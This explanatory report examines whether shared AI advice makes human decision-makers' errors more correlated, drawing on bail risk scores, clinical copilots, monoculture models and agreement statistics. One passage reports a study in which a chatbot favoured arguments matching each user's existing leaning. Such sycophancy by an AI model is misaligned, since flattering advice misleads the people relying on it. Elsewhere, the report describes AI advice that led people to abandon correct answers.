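# Whether AI Advice Makes Human Decision-Makers' Judgments More Alike

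## What it means for judgments to become more alike

AI advice is output from a computer system that a person sees before making their own decision. For example, a judge reads a score for the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date. A doctor reads a list of possible diagnoses, and a writer asks a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) for a draft. The person who makes the final decision is usually called the human in the loop. Most research has compared one person's decisions with and without such advice. Few studies have measured how the advice affects consistency between different people's decisions, as Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues observed in *(De)Noise* (2024).

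That consistency becomes important when many people take advice from the same system, or from systems that give similar answers. This report calls both cases shared advice. Under shared advice, people's judgments and mistakes may both become more alike. This matters particularly to institutions, because many of them rely on checks, which are people or bodies whose task is to catch the errors of others. For example, two readers examine each mammogram in the English breast screening programme, journals send a manuscript to several referees, and higher courts review the decisions of lower ones.

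### Why a second opinion has to err on different cases

A second opinion corrects the first only when the first is wrong and the second is right, and if both are wrong, it confirms the mistake. Research on the wisdom of crowds applies the same idea to larger groups. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting usually beats a single person's judgment when each voter does better than chance and the voters' errors are not strongly correlated, because individual errors then cancel out.

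*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the arithmetic for two judgments that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, but if their errors are fully shared, both are wrong in 20%. Each judge is 80% accurate either way, so testing them separately would not show the difference. The effect reverses when the work fails if either judgment is wrong, because independent errors then spoil 36% of cases and fully shared errors spoil 20%. Shared errors therefore do harm when the second judgment is meant as a check, to make up for a failure of the first.

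AI advice is a kind of second opinion, and it may rest partly on the same evidence as the person's own judgment. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's recommendation. If she overlooks an overlap between the two, she counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. The model shows only that this can happen, not that AI help generally lowers accuracy. In the data Bennouna analyses, assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, although workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that ideal statistical reasoning would give it.

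### Three kinds of advice

Risk scores for judges are the simplest kind of advice. The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use at bail hearings, consists of three scores whose weights come from past data. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where another set of rules combined the scores with other considerations into one overall recommendation. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The advice fits on a printout, and the same formula produces it for every judge.

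Decision support for clinicians is more varied. Some systems mark findings on an image. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool that transcribes the doctor-patient conversation as it happens and shows a changing list of likely diagnoses with short reasons, as well as questions to ask and examinations to consider.

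A writer may ask a language model for ideas, an outline, a full draft or grammar corrections, and a referee may ask for a list of a manuscript's weaknesses. Often there is no single recommendation to accept or reject, and no right answer to check the result against. Researchers in this area therefore tend to study homogenization, a fall in the variety of texts or judgments across a group of people. Finding that texts have become more similar does not by itself show that people are making similar mistakes.

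### Averages, agreement and kappa

Studies often run together three things that can move separately: similar averages across people, agreement case by case, and error correlation.

Similar averages are weak evidence that judgments have converged. Two judges who each detain 30 of the same 100 arrested people have identical detention rates, even if they detain none of the same people. Averages can also differ when people agree on most cases. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal and another calls 9, a rate 50% higher. But the 9 include all 6 that the first called abnormal, so the two agree on 17 of the 20 recordings.

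Agreement is how often different people reach the same judgment on the same case, whether or not it is right. Some of it would arise by luck, and kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two readers judge the same 100 cases, each calls 20 positive, and 14 of those positives coincide. Each reader then has 6 positives that the other calls negative, and both call the remaining 74 cases negative, so observed agreement is (14 + 74) / 100 = 0.88. If each reader assigned 20 positives at random, both would say "positive" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and "negative" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of disagreement, which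 many people will find easier. These readers disagree on 12 cases, whereas chance would produce 32 disagreements.

Kappa depends partly on how many cases people call positive, which is a known weakness when positives are rare, as they are in screening. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed decisions on 401,682 women in England, with two readers separately deciding whether to recall each woman for further tests. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, yet kappa was 0.62 for both, because recalls were rarer at the later screens. Among first screens, the readers agreed less often on women with cancer than on women without it (89.8% against 93.6%), but kappa was higher for the women with cancer (0.79 against 0.59). A change in kappa after AI advice is introduced may therefore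 reflect only a change in how many cases people call positive.

### Why agreement does not settle the question

Error correlation is the degree to which people are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. Unlike agreement, it cannot be measured without knowing the right answers. The table shows why this difference matters for two readers who judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | 10 errors each, independent | 10 errors each, 8 shared | 2 errors each, independent |
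|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 | about 96 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 | about 0 |
| Cases on which they agree | 82 | 96 | about 96 |
| First reader's errors that the second catches | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | nearly all |

In the first two columns, each reader is right in 90 of 100 cases. When their errors are independent, they share about one error, and the second reader catches nine of the first reader's ten. When they share eight errors, agreement rises from 82 cases to 96, and the second reader catches only two. Both readers are as accurate as before, but the second reading has lost most of its value as a check. Agreement is also 96 in the last column, but there it is because both readers have become much more accurate. The rise in agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether the readers became more accurate or came to share more errors.

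The problem is worst among accurate judges. Two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, so raw agreement largely reflects accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, address this by marking each answer right or wrong and applying kappa to the marks instead of the answers. They call the result error consistency. For the first column of the table it is 0, and for the middle column it is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that if two observers are equally accurate, this number equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently on the rest, to produce the overlap. The readers in the middle column behave as if one had copied about 78% of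 the other's answers. This does not show that anyone copied, since two people may fail on the same case because it is hard.

For numerical judgments, the measure must also account for the direction of errors. If one person prices a flat too high and another prices it too low, they do not share an error. Researchers therefore correlate signed errors, the estimate minus the truth. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, correlated the errors of three language models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research gives for human forecasters. The comparison is loose because each error subtracts the same outcome, 0 or 1, so forecasts that stay near the middle will have correlated errors whatever the reasoning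 behind them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who consult different companies' models receive independent advice.

### Unaided people already share errors

People's errors can be far from independent even without AI, as the mammogram readers show. In the data of Quinn and colleagues, 1,279 women at first screens had a cancer diagnosis by the end of their next screening round. The first reader did not recall 541 of them, the second did not recall 512, and neither recalled 461. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 217. Many of the actual misses were perhaps unavoidable, since 559 of the 1,279 cancers were found only between screens or at the next one, and some may not have been visible on the earlier image.

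Beaumaster and Schrater find the same pattern in three other collections of human judgments. Three people labelling photographs were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The ratio was 2.7 both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting world events. Some of the extra shared error in the forecasts may come from seeing teammates' forecasts. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, while forecasters who had only received the same training showed no excess. Teams may not have been assigned at random, so this is only an association. But AI advice resembles a teammate's forecast more than a training course in that it arrives case by case.

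The proper comparison for aided people is therefore this unaided human baseline, and the quantity of interest is what advice adds to it.

### What a good test needs

A test of that addition needs several people to judge the same cases, some with advice and some without, preferably assigned at random. In the Dane County trial, staff calculated a risk score for every case and showed it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit, which is close to random assignment. But *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that all the cases in the published analysis went to one judge, so the trial cannot show whether different judges' decisions became more alike.

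The test also needs cases where the right answer is known. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% with AI, but readers also followed most of the system's wrong outputs, which could be detected only by comparing their answers with a reference standard. The test is harder to apply to bail decisions, because nobody learns whether a detained person would have returned to court.

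Measuring how far advice makes judgments more alike also requires a record of what the system would have advised the unaided group. Cusacovich and colleagues kept such a record in a study of 260 simulated consultations by thirteen Spanish family doctors. The system generated suggestions in the background even when the doctor could not see them. When the leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the aided doctors' first diagnoses matched it, after statistical adjustment, but so did 38.8% of the unaided doctors' first diagnoses. Without the unaided figure, the 55.8% could be mistaken for heavy automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The advice can account for at most the 17-point difference, which could be chance with so few doctors (P = 0.09). One of the three authors lists an affiliation with the company that makes the tool.

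Studies may also be too small to detect a change in error consistency. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 cases, the margin of uncertainty around this measure spans about 0.2, enough to hide a substantial change. Other studies have a suitable design but report a different quantity. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to price the same 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates, with one group seeing a statistical model's prediction beside each. With the model's help, estimates moved on average about $105,000 closer to the true price and about $122,000 closer to the average estimate of all participants. Estimates move closer to the group's average when people's errors shrink, but also when everyone adopts the same error. The model's predictions were off by $143,200 on average, so participants could have adopted its errors.

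There are three competing views of shared advice. The first is that it leads people to make the same mistakes, because they struggle to tell correct advice from incorrect, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports, and many of them will accept the same wrong output. The second is that people keep their own judgment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the Dane County judge's decisions departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. The third is that convergence is mostly a gain, because much of the difference between people is noise (unwanted variation between judgments of the same case), and accurate advice reduces it.

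## The case that shared advice makes people err together

People who hold the first view can grant that AI advice makes each person more accurate and still worry about its effect on the group. Someone who moves halfway toward an adviser's estimate takes on half of the adviser's error. If her colleagues do the same with the same adviser, they all share that error, so they cannot detect it by comparing their judgments or remove it by averaging them.

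### A model of several people with one adviser

Suppose several people estimate the same quantity, such as the price of a flat. Each person's unaided estimate has an error that is zero on average and has variance s² (its average squared size). The errors of any two people have correlation r. An AI system then shows everyone the same estimate, whose error is also zero on average, has variance t² and is unrelated to theirs. Each person moves a fraction w of the way toward the AI's estimate, where w, the weight on advice, is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

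Each person's final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the error of the advice. Since these two parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

variance = (1 − w)²s² + w²t²

The next step is the covariance of two people's final errors, which measures how far the errors move together. Their own errors contribute (1 − w)²rs², because they are only partly correlated. The advice contributes its full w²t², because both people received the same error:

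covariance = (1 − w)²rs² + w²t²

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the error correlation:

error correlation = [(1 − w)²rs² + w²t²] / [(1 − w)²s² + w²t²]

For any weight above 0 this is higher than r, unless r is already 1.

Now let s = t = 1, so that the advice is as accurate as one unaided person, and let r = 0.2. At w = 0.5, each person's error variance halves, from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The covariance rises from 0.2 to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, so the error correlation triples, from 0.2 to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

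Whether advice helps a panel depends on the panel's size. Averaging reduces only the errors that people do not share, so the average of n estimates has an error variance of covariance + (variance − covariance) / n. This equals 0.2 + 0.8/n without advice and 0.3 + 0.2/n when people give the advice a weight of 0.5. The two are equal at n = 6, so advice helps smaller panels and harms larger ones.

| People in the panel | Error variance of the average, no advice | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
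|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Very many | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) states the general rule that a group becomes more accurate if its diversity falls by less than the average individual error does, and less accurate if it falls by more. In a very large panel whose members give the shared advice a weight of 0.5, individual error variance falls by 0.5, but the variance between members falls by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the error variance of the panel's average judgment rises by 0.1.

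At a weight of 0.3, by contrast, the panel's error variance is 0.188 + 0.392/n, which is lower than without advice at every panel size. For a very large panel, advice starts to raise the error variance when the weight exceeds w = 2rs² / (t² + rs²), or one third in this example. Below that weight, advice does not raise the error variance of a panel of any size. But a person who wants to minimize her own error has no reason to stay below it, because her best weight is 0.5, whereas a very large panel does best if everyone chooses one sixth.

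These results depend on several assumptions. The first is that the advice is no more accurate than a single person. If its error variance were below 0.6 instead of 1, a weight of 0.5 would not harm any panel, however large. The same would be true if the correlation between people's unaided errors were above one third, because averaging would then remove less of their error. The model also assumes that everyone gives the advice the same weight, whether it is good or bad. In practice, people differ in the weight they give it, and those who could recognise bad advice would take on less of its error.

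AI systems learn largely from human records and may repeat human mistakes. The unaided Spanish family doctors, for example, often made the same wrong diagnosis as the system. Assuming that the advice's errors are unrelated to people's own can therefore make it look more helpful than it is. If the advice's error is correlated at 0.2 with each person's error, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 harms every panel of more than three people, and even a weight of 0.3 harms panels of six or more.

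Most checks involve two or three people, and in the model, advice compares better for groups of that size. A pair that gives the advice a weight of 0.5 is more accurate than a pair without advice, but the second person contributes less. Without advice, adding a second opinion cuts the error variance by 40%, from 1 to 0.6. With advice, the cut is only 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4, so an institution that pays for a second reader would get half the proportional improvement.

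### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists and philosophers call this problem algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that algorithmic monoculture can make decisions worse even in ordinary conditions, without an unexpected shock like a crop disease.

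In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The two evaluators err independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off using whatever the other firm does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms used their evaluators.

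If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's runner-up. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would often get that evaluator's first choice. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a first choice is better on average than a runner-up. An algorithm that is only as accurate as the evaluator is therefore not worth sharing. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. The second condition is that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for the other firm, so at that point the two firms would still do better in total if both kept their evaluators. If the algorithm is very slightly better than this, both firms adopt it and the average quality of their hires falls.

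Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the first condition with a committee that has two posts to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee can hire the runner-up from the same ranking, or meet again and re-rank the remaining candidates. Under the first condition it should meet again, because the new ranking, though no more accurate, doesn't carry over the errors of the first.

The theorem shows that such algorithms exist, but not that they are common. A sufficiently accurate algorithm improves hiring even when both firms use it. Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the objections to monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe the loss in the two-firm model as modest and limited to particular conditions. They also find it implausible to assume, as the model does, that human errors are independent, because hiring managers share biases,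 such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with a non-native accent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Part of this defence rests on competition. If every firm follows the same ranking, a firm that finds good candidates the others overlooked will profit, so it has a reason to look for independent information. People who check others' decisions usually lack this incentive. A second reader or referee who ignores the shared advice and looks elsewhere does the extra work alone and is seldom rewarded for it.

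Defenders of shared algorithms also argue that a single algorithm can combine many separate judgments. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan with 1,000 candidates, hiring was best when all firms used the average of many independent estimates. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms sharing one ordinary estimate did somewhat worse. This shows that sharing advice is harmless if the advice already contains what everyone knows. But people must first produce the independent estimates, and they can no longer do so once they have all consulted the same system.

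Hedden and Raghavan consider an objection about learning to be perhaps the most compelling. They simulate people who take turns choosing between two options, always picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same record, everyone may abandon it and never find out that it was better. Groups with separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. An error in shared advice may also last longer if everyone accepts it, because no one gathers the experience that would expose it. A few people departing from the advice can be enough to prevent this, and large online platforms already experiment deliberately.

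### Knowledge that the machine lacks

Experiments by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, point to the same conflict between individual and group accuracy. With AI advice, people's choices became individually more accurate but also more similar, and people lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what they know that the AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people with AI advice made far less effective decisions than groups without it.

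These results closely match the model's prediction for large panels, although the group result comes from a simulation, not from real groups deciding together. Fügener and colleagues also tested remedies such as personalising the advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups. That also fits the model, since people who receive different advice need not make the same error.

People's unique knowledge is most valuable when the AI is wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which researchers simulated groups of people, groups of AI models and mixed groups. When the AI failed, people often knew the correct diagnosis, and mixed groups were more accurate. On the first view, an institution loses this benefit if its staff see the AI's answer before forming their own.

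Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, extend the argument from single decisions to habits of thought. Their opinion article draws on linguistics, psychology and computer science. They argue that a language model favours common expressions and lines of reasoning over rare ones because it learns the statistical regularities of its training text. Training on people's ratings of its answers tends to reduce variety further. A few such models now produce text for hundreds of millions of people. Schools, books and search engines also made people more alike, but people still had to absorb the material and apply it themselves, whereas a language model can supply the finished reasoning. Some of what people write under this influence then becomes training data for later models.

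If Sourati and colleagues are right, r in the formula would rise over time. People would share more errors even when judging without advice, and AI systems' errors would increasingly match theirs. However, their article does not measure shared error, and much of the evidence it cites concerns style. In one set of experiments, having language models polish texts such as Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays made it harder to predict the author's politics, personality, gender or age. A text can lose such traces while its author's opinion stays the same. Sourati and colleagues also accept that some standardization makes communication and coordination easier, and that a standard language can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects.

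### Whether using different vendors helps

An institution could try to avoid a monoculture by having its staff use systems from different companies. In the model, two people with different advisers no longer share all of the advice's error, so the term w²t² in the covariance becomes qw²t², where q is the correlation between the two systems' errors. With the earlier numbers and a weight of 0.5, advice harms no panel if q is below 0.6. Spiro's average for three companies' models is higher, at 0.77. If every panel member used a different model and the models' errors had that correlation, advice would begin to do harm at 13 people instead of seven. This is only an illustration, because Spiro's figure probably overstates the overlap for the reasons given earlier, but it shows that using different vendors can reduce the harm without eliminating it.

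Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, also found that different companies' models give similar answers. They gave creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork, and another for ten words as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used seven models from seven different developers, to avoid including closely related models. Wenger and Kenett converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the distances between them. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's answers were, even though the models did at least as well as people on individual originality. Instructing the models to be more creative increased their variety only slightly. The models date from 2024. The tests also have no wrong answers, so the results are evidence of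 similar ideas, not of shared mistakes.

Legal judgments are closer to the decisions this report is concerned with. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, what would be legally reasonable in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many minutes a traffic stop should take. Compared with the answers of 500 people surveyed, the models' answers broadly tracked human opinion but varied less and tended to favour the government and corporations more. There is no correct number of minutes for a traffic stop, so these differences are not strictly errors. But if the models lean the same way, people who consult different models will all receive advice with that lean, and averaging their opinions will not remove it. Patel and colleagues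 describe their results as initial and in need of confirmation.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and tested how well people and language models could predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. Models with different training kept giving the same answer, even when the researchers varied the prompts. Much of this agreement follows from accuracy, since two models that are each right 88% of the time must both be right in at least 76% of cases.

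The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but they were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one third from the wording of the particular contract. If different models rely on the same general expectations, they will probably fail on the same unusual contracts, and a lawyer who asks a second model will get the same wrong answer. This is an inference, because the models' agreement across all contracts does not show how often they make the same errors. Shared errors would not make the advice useless, because the models outperformed every human group even on the unusual contracts.

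There is also evidence that models do not share all their errors. In the analysis described by the Max Planck Society, combining several AI models improved diagnosis, which could not have happened if they had all failed on the same cases. But people may treat agreement between models as stronger confirmation than it is. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews research finding that advice from several sources helps most when the sources are independent, and that pressure to conform can let the majority opinion dominate. A person who sees three models agree may reasonably give their answer more weight, but if the models share most of their errors, she has learned little more than she would have from one.

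Chatbot advice can also make people's choices more alike even when it adapts to each user by favoring what they already lean toward. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% had expected those choices to move further apart. But accuracy on tasks with right answers also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured how close people's choices were,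 not whether their remaining errors coincided.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The case for shared error is strongest where people give up a correct judgment to follow wrong advice. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants judged ten health statements before and after seeing AI feedback, which was deliberately wrong for five of them. The majority opinion did not change on any of those five when the AI gave only a verdict of true or false. When the AI added a plausible explanation, the majority switched to the wrong answer on all three statements it had previously judged correctly. This is direct evidence that shared advice can make a majority vote wrong, although it rests on very few statements. It also suggests that a convincing explanation can mislead people more than a verdict alone.

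Larger experiments found an even stronger effect on individuals. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about visual details in films, such as the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. They chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the second experiment, they declined 44% of questions without AI, but only 3% when they could ask it for advice. Across the conditions without a reward for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

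Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped a little. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, incentives raised the share of correct answers among advised people from 7% to 14%, but unadvised people still got 27% right. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice. That is also the tipping point in the panel example. Here people seem to have moved much further, perhaps because few had a firm answer of their own. But some must also have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, since advised people gave fewer correct answers in total.

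The loss of "I don't know" answers by itself weakens checks. A second reader who says they are unsure prompts someone to look again, but one who confidently repeats a wrong answer appears to confirm it. In the last experiment, without incentives, unadvised people answered about 38% of questions wrongly and declined to answer another 35%. Advised people answered about 92% wrongly. At those rates, if errors were independent, two unadvised people would both answer wrongly on about 15% of questions, and two advised people on about 84%.

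That increase would occur even if the advised people's errors were independent, because those people were wrong so often. It is therefore not evidence of error correlation, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure. They also did not report how often participants gave the same wrong answer, and their design made such matches less likely. In all but the first experiment, each participant who received advice saw one of three stored answers, chosen at random. For the pirate ship, these were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Two people who followed the advice would have seen the same answer only a third of the time.

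The same model gave different participants these three answers in the first experiment. When a language model gets a question wrong, it may thus give different people different wrong answers, whereas a risk formula gives everyone the same score for the same case. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered most of the film questions correctly, but all three were wrong about what vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. One answered that she drives a scooter, another that she has no car of her own, and the third named the wrong model of Toyota. Two people who had consulted different models would both have been wrong, but their disagreement would have given them a reason to check.

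## The case that people keep their own judgment, and the record of judges with risk scores

The participants in the film experiments had little knowledge to set against the AI's advice and little to lose from being wrong. Professionals usually know more and have more to lose. According to the second view of shared advice, they keep their own judgment because they have information the system lacks, they must answer for their decisions, and some of them follow advice much more closely than others. The same advice can then reach many people without leading them all to make the same errors.

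Courts are a good place to test this view because American judges have had statistical risk scores for decades, and court records let researchers compare thousands of decisions with a tool's recommendations. Judges also have information that the scores don't use. In the Dane County trial, the defence lawyer sometimes told the judge how long the arrested person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there. The Public Safety Assessment uses only the person's age and a few facts about their criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates.

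### How advice can drive people apart

In the previous section's model, everyone gives the advice the same weight, so shared advice always brings judgments closer together. Suppose two judges, on their own, would sentence the same offender to 14 and 6 months, and both give a weight of 0.5 to advice of 8 months. Their sentences become 11 and 7 months, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 months to 4.

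Advice can make judgments less alike when judges give it different weights. Suppose two judges would each impose 10 months without advice. The advice is 4 months, and one judge gives it a weight of 0.1 while the other gives it 0.6. Their sentences become 9.4 and 6.4 months, so the same advice has created a three-month difference between judges who had agreed.

For a larger group, let v be the variance of the judges' unaided sentences, m their average weight on advice, k² the variance of those weights, and g the distance between the advice and the average unaided sentence. If a judge's weight is unrelated to her unaided sentence, then:

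variance after advice = [(1 − m)² + k²]v + k²g²

The first term is normally smaller than v, because the advice pulls everyone toward the same point. The second term grows with g, because judges who follow distant advice move away from those who do not. If unaided sentences have a standard deviation of 2 months, and weights average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.25, advice narrows the differences between judges when it lies within about 5.7 months of their average and widens them beyond that. A tool that largely matches existing practice should therefore make judges' sentences more alike, while a tool that legislators introduce to change practice may make them less alike.

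People's errors are also less alike when they give the advice different weights. In the earlier example, the advice was as accurate as one unaided person, and people's unaided errors had a correlation of 0.2. If two people both give the advice a weight of 0.35, their errors have a correlation of 0.38. If their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, which have the same average, the correlation is 0.20, no higher than without advice, because one person mostly keeps her own errors and the other mostly adopts the advice's errors. The average of their two judgments is only slightly less accurate than with equal weights (an error variance of 0.40 against 0.38). In this example, differences in how far people follow advice help keep a second opinion independent, as the second view holds.

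### A judge who often agreed anyway

Like the study of Spanish family doctors, the Dane County trial kept a record of the advice even for cases in which the decision-maker did not see it. The judge saw the recommendation in only about half of the 1,891 cases. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court without a deposit. The table gives rates calculated from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

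| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time, but the advice accounts for only 5.6 percentage points of that, with a standard error of 2.0. If the advice moved decisions only toward the recommendation, it changed about a fifth of the decisions where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it.

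*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that the tool had little effect on the judge's decisions on average. The share of people who received cash bail barely changed, but cash bail became more common among those for whom the tool recommended it and less common among the rest. Agreement between the judge and the tool, measured by kappa, rose from 0.30 to 0.43.

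The researchers found no significant difference between the judge's error rates with and without the advice. Nobody can observe whether a person who had to pay bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. But random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have, so this unknown share cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The researchers also estimated that the tool alone would have made worse decisions than the judge, especially by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have offended. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was harsher in about 70% of cases.

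This judge therefore had good reason to resist the advice, and mostly did. The result supports the second view, but only for one judge.

### Wide differences between judges

In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined two statewide reforms, which offer evidence on many judges. A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk score a compulsory part of bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. If judges had always followed that default, the share of these defendants who left jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

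The typical Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing statewide in 2002. Legislators wanted to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders and divert them from prison or jail, for example to probation. Among eligible offenders, the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

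The Virginia score's limited influence also faded. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research in which the state's judges at first changed their sentencing in response to the tool but later relied on it less. *Man and machine* treats this decline as a reason to worry less about automation bias, since growing dependence would have produced the opposite trend. However, research reviewed in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) found that the early effect in Kentucky faded as administrators' support for the tool waned. A fading effect may therefore reflect weaker encouragement from administrators as well as judges' own experience with the tool.

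*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found similar variation in bail decisions. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed it, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

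These figures may largely reflect how lenient judges are rather than how much weight they give the advice. Judges differed in leniency long before risk scores existed. A judge who releases 70% of low-risk defendants will appear to follow 70% of the release recommendations even if she never looks at them, and a stricter colleague who also ignores the tool may appear to follow 40%. The rate at which the Dane County judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen shows how large this effect can be.

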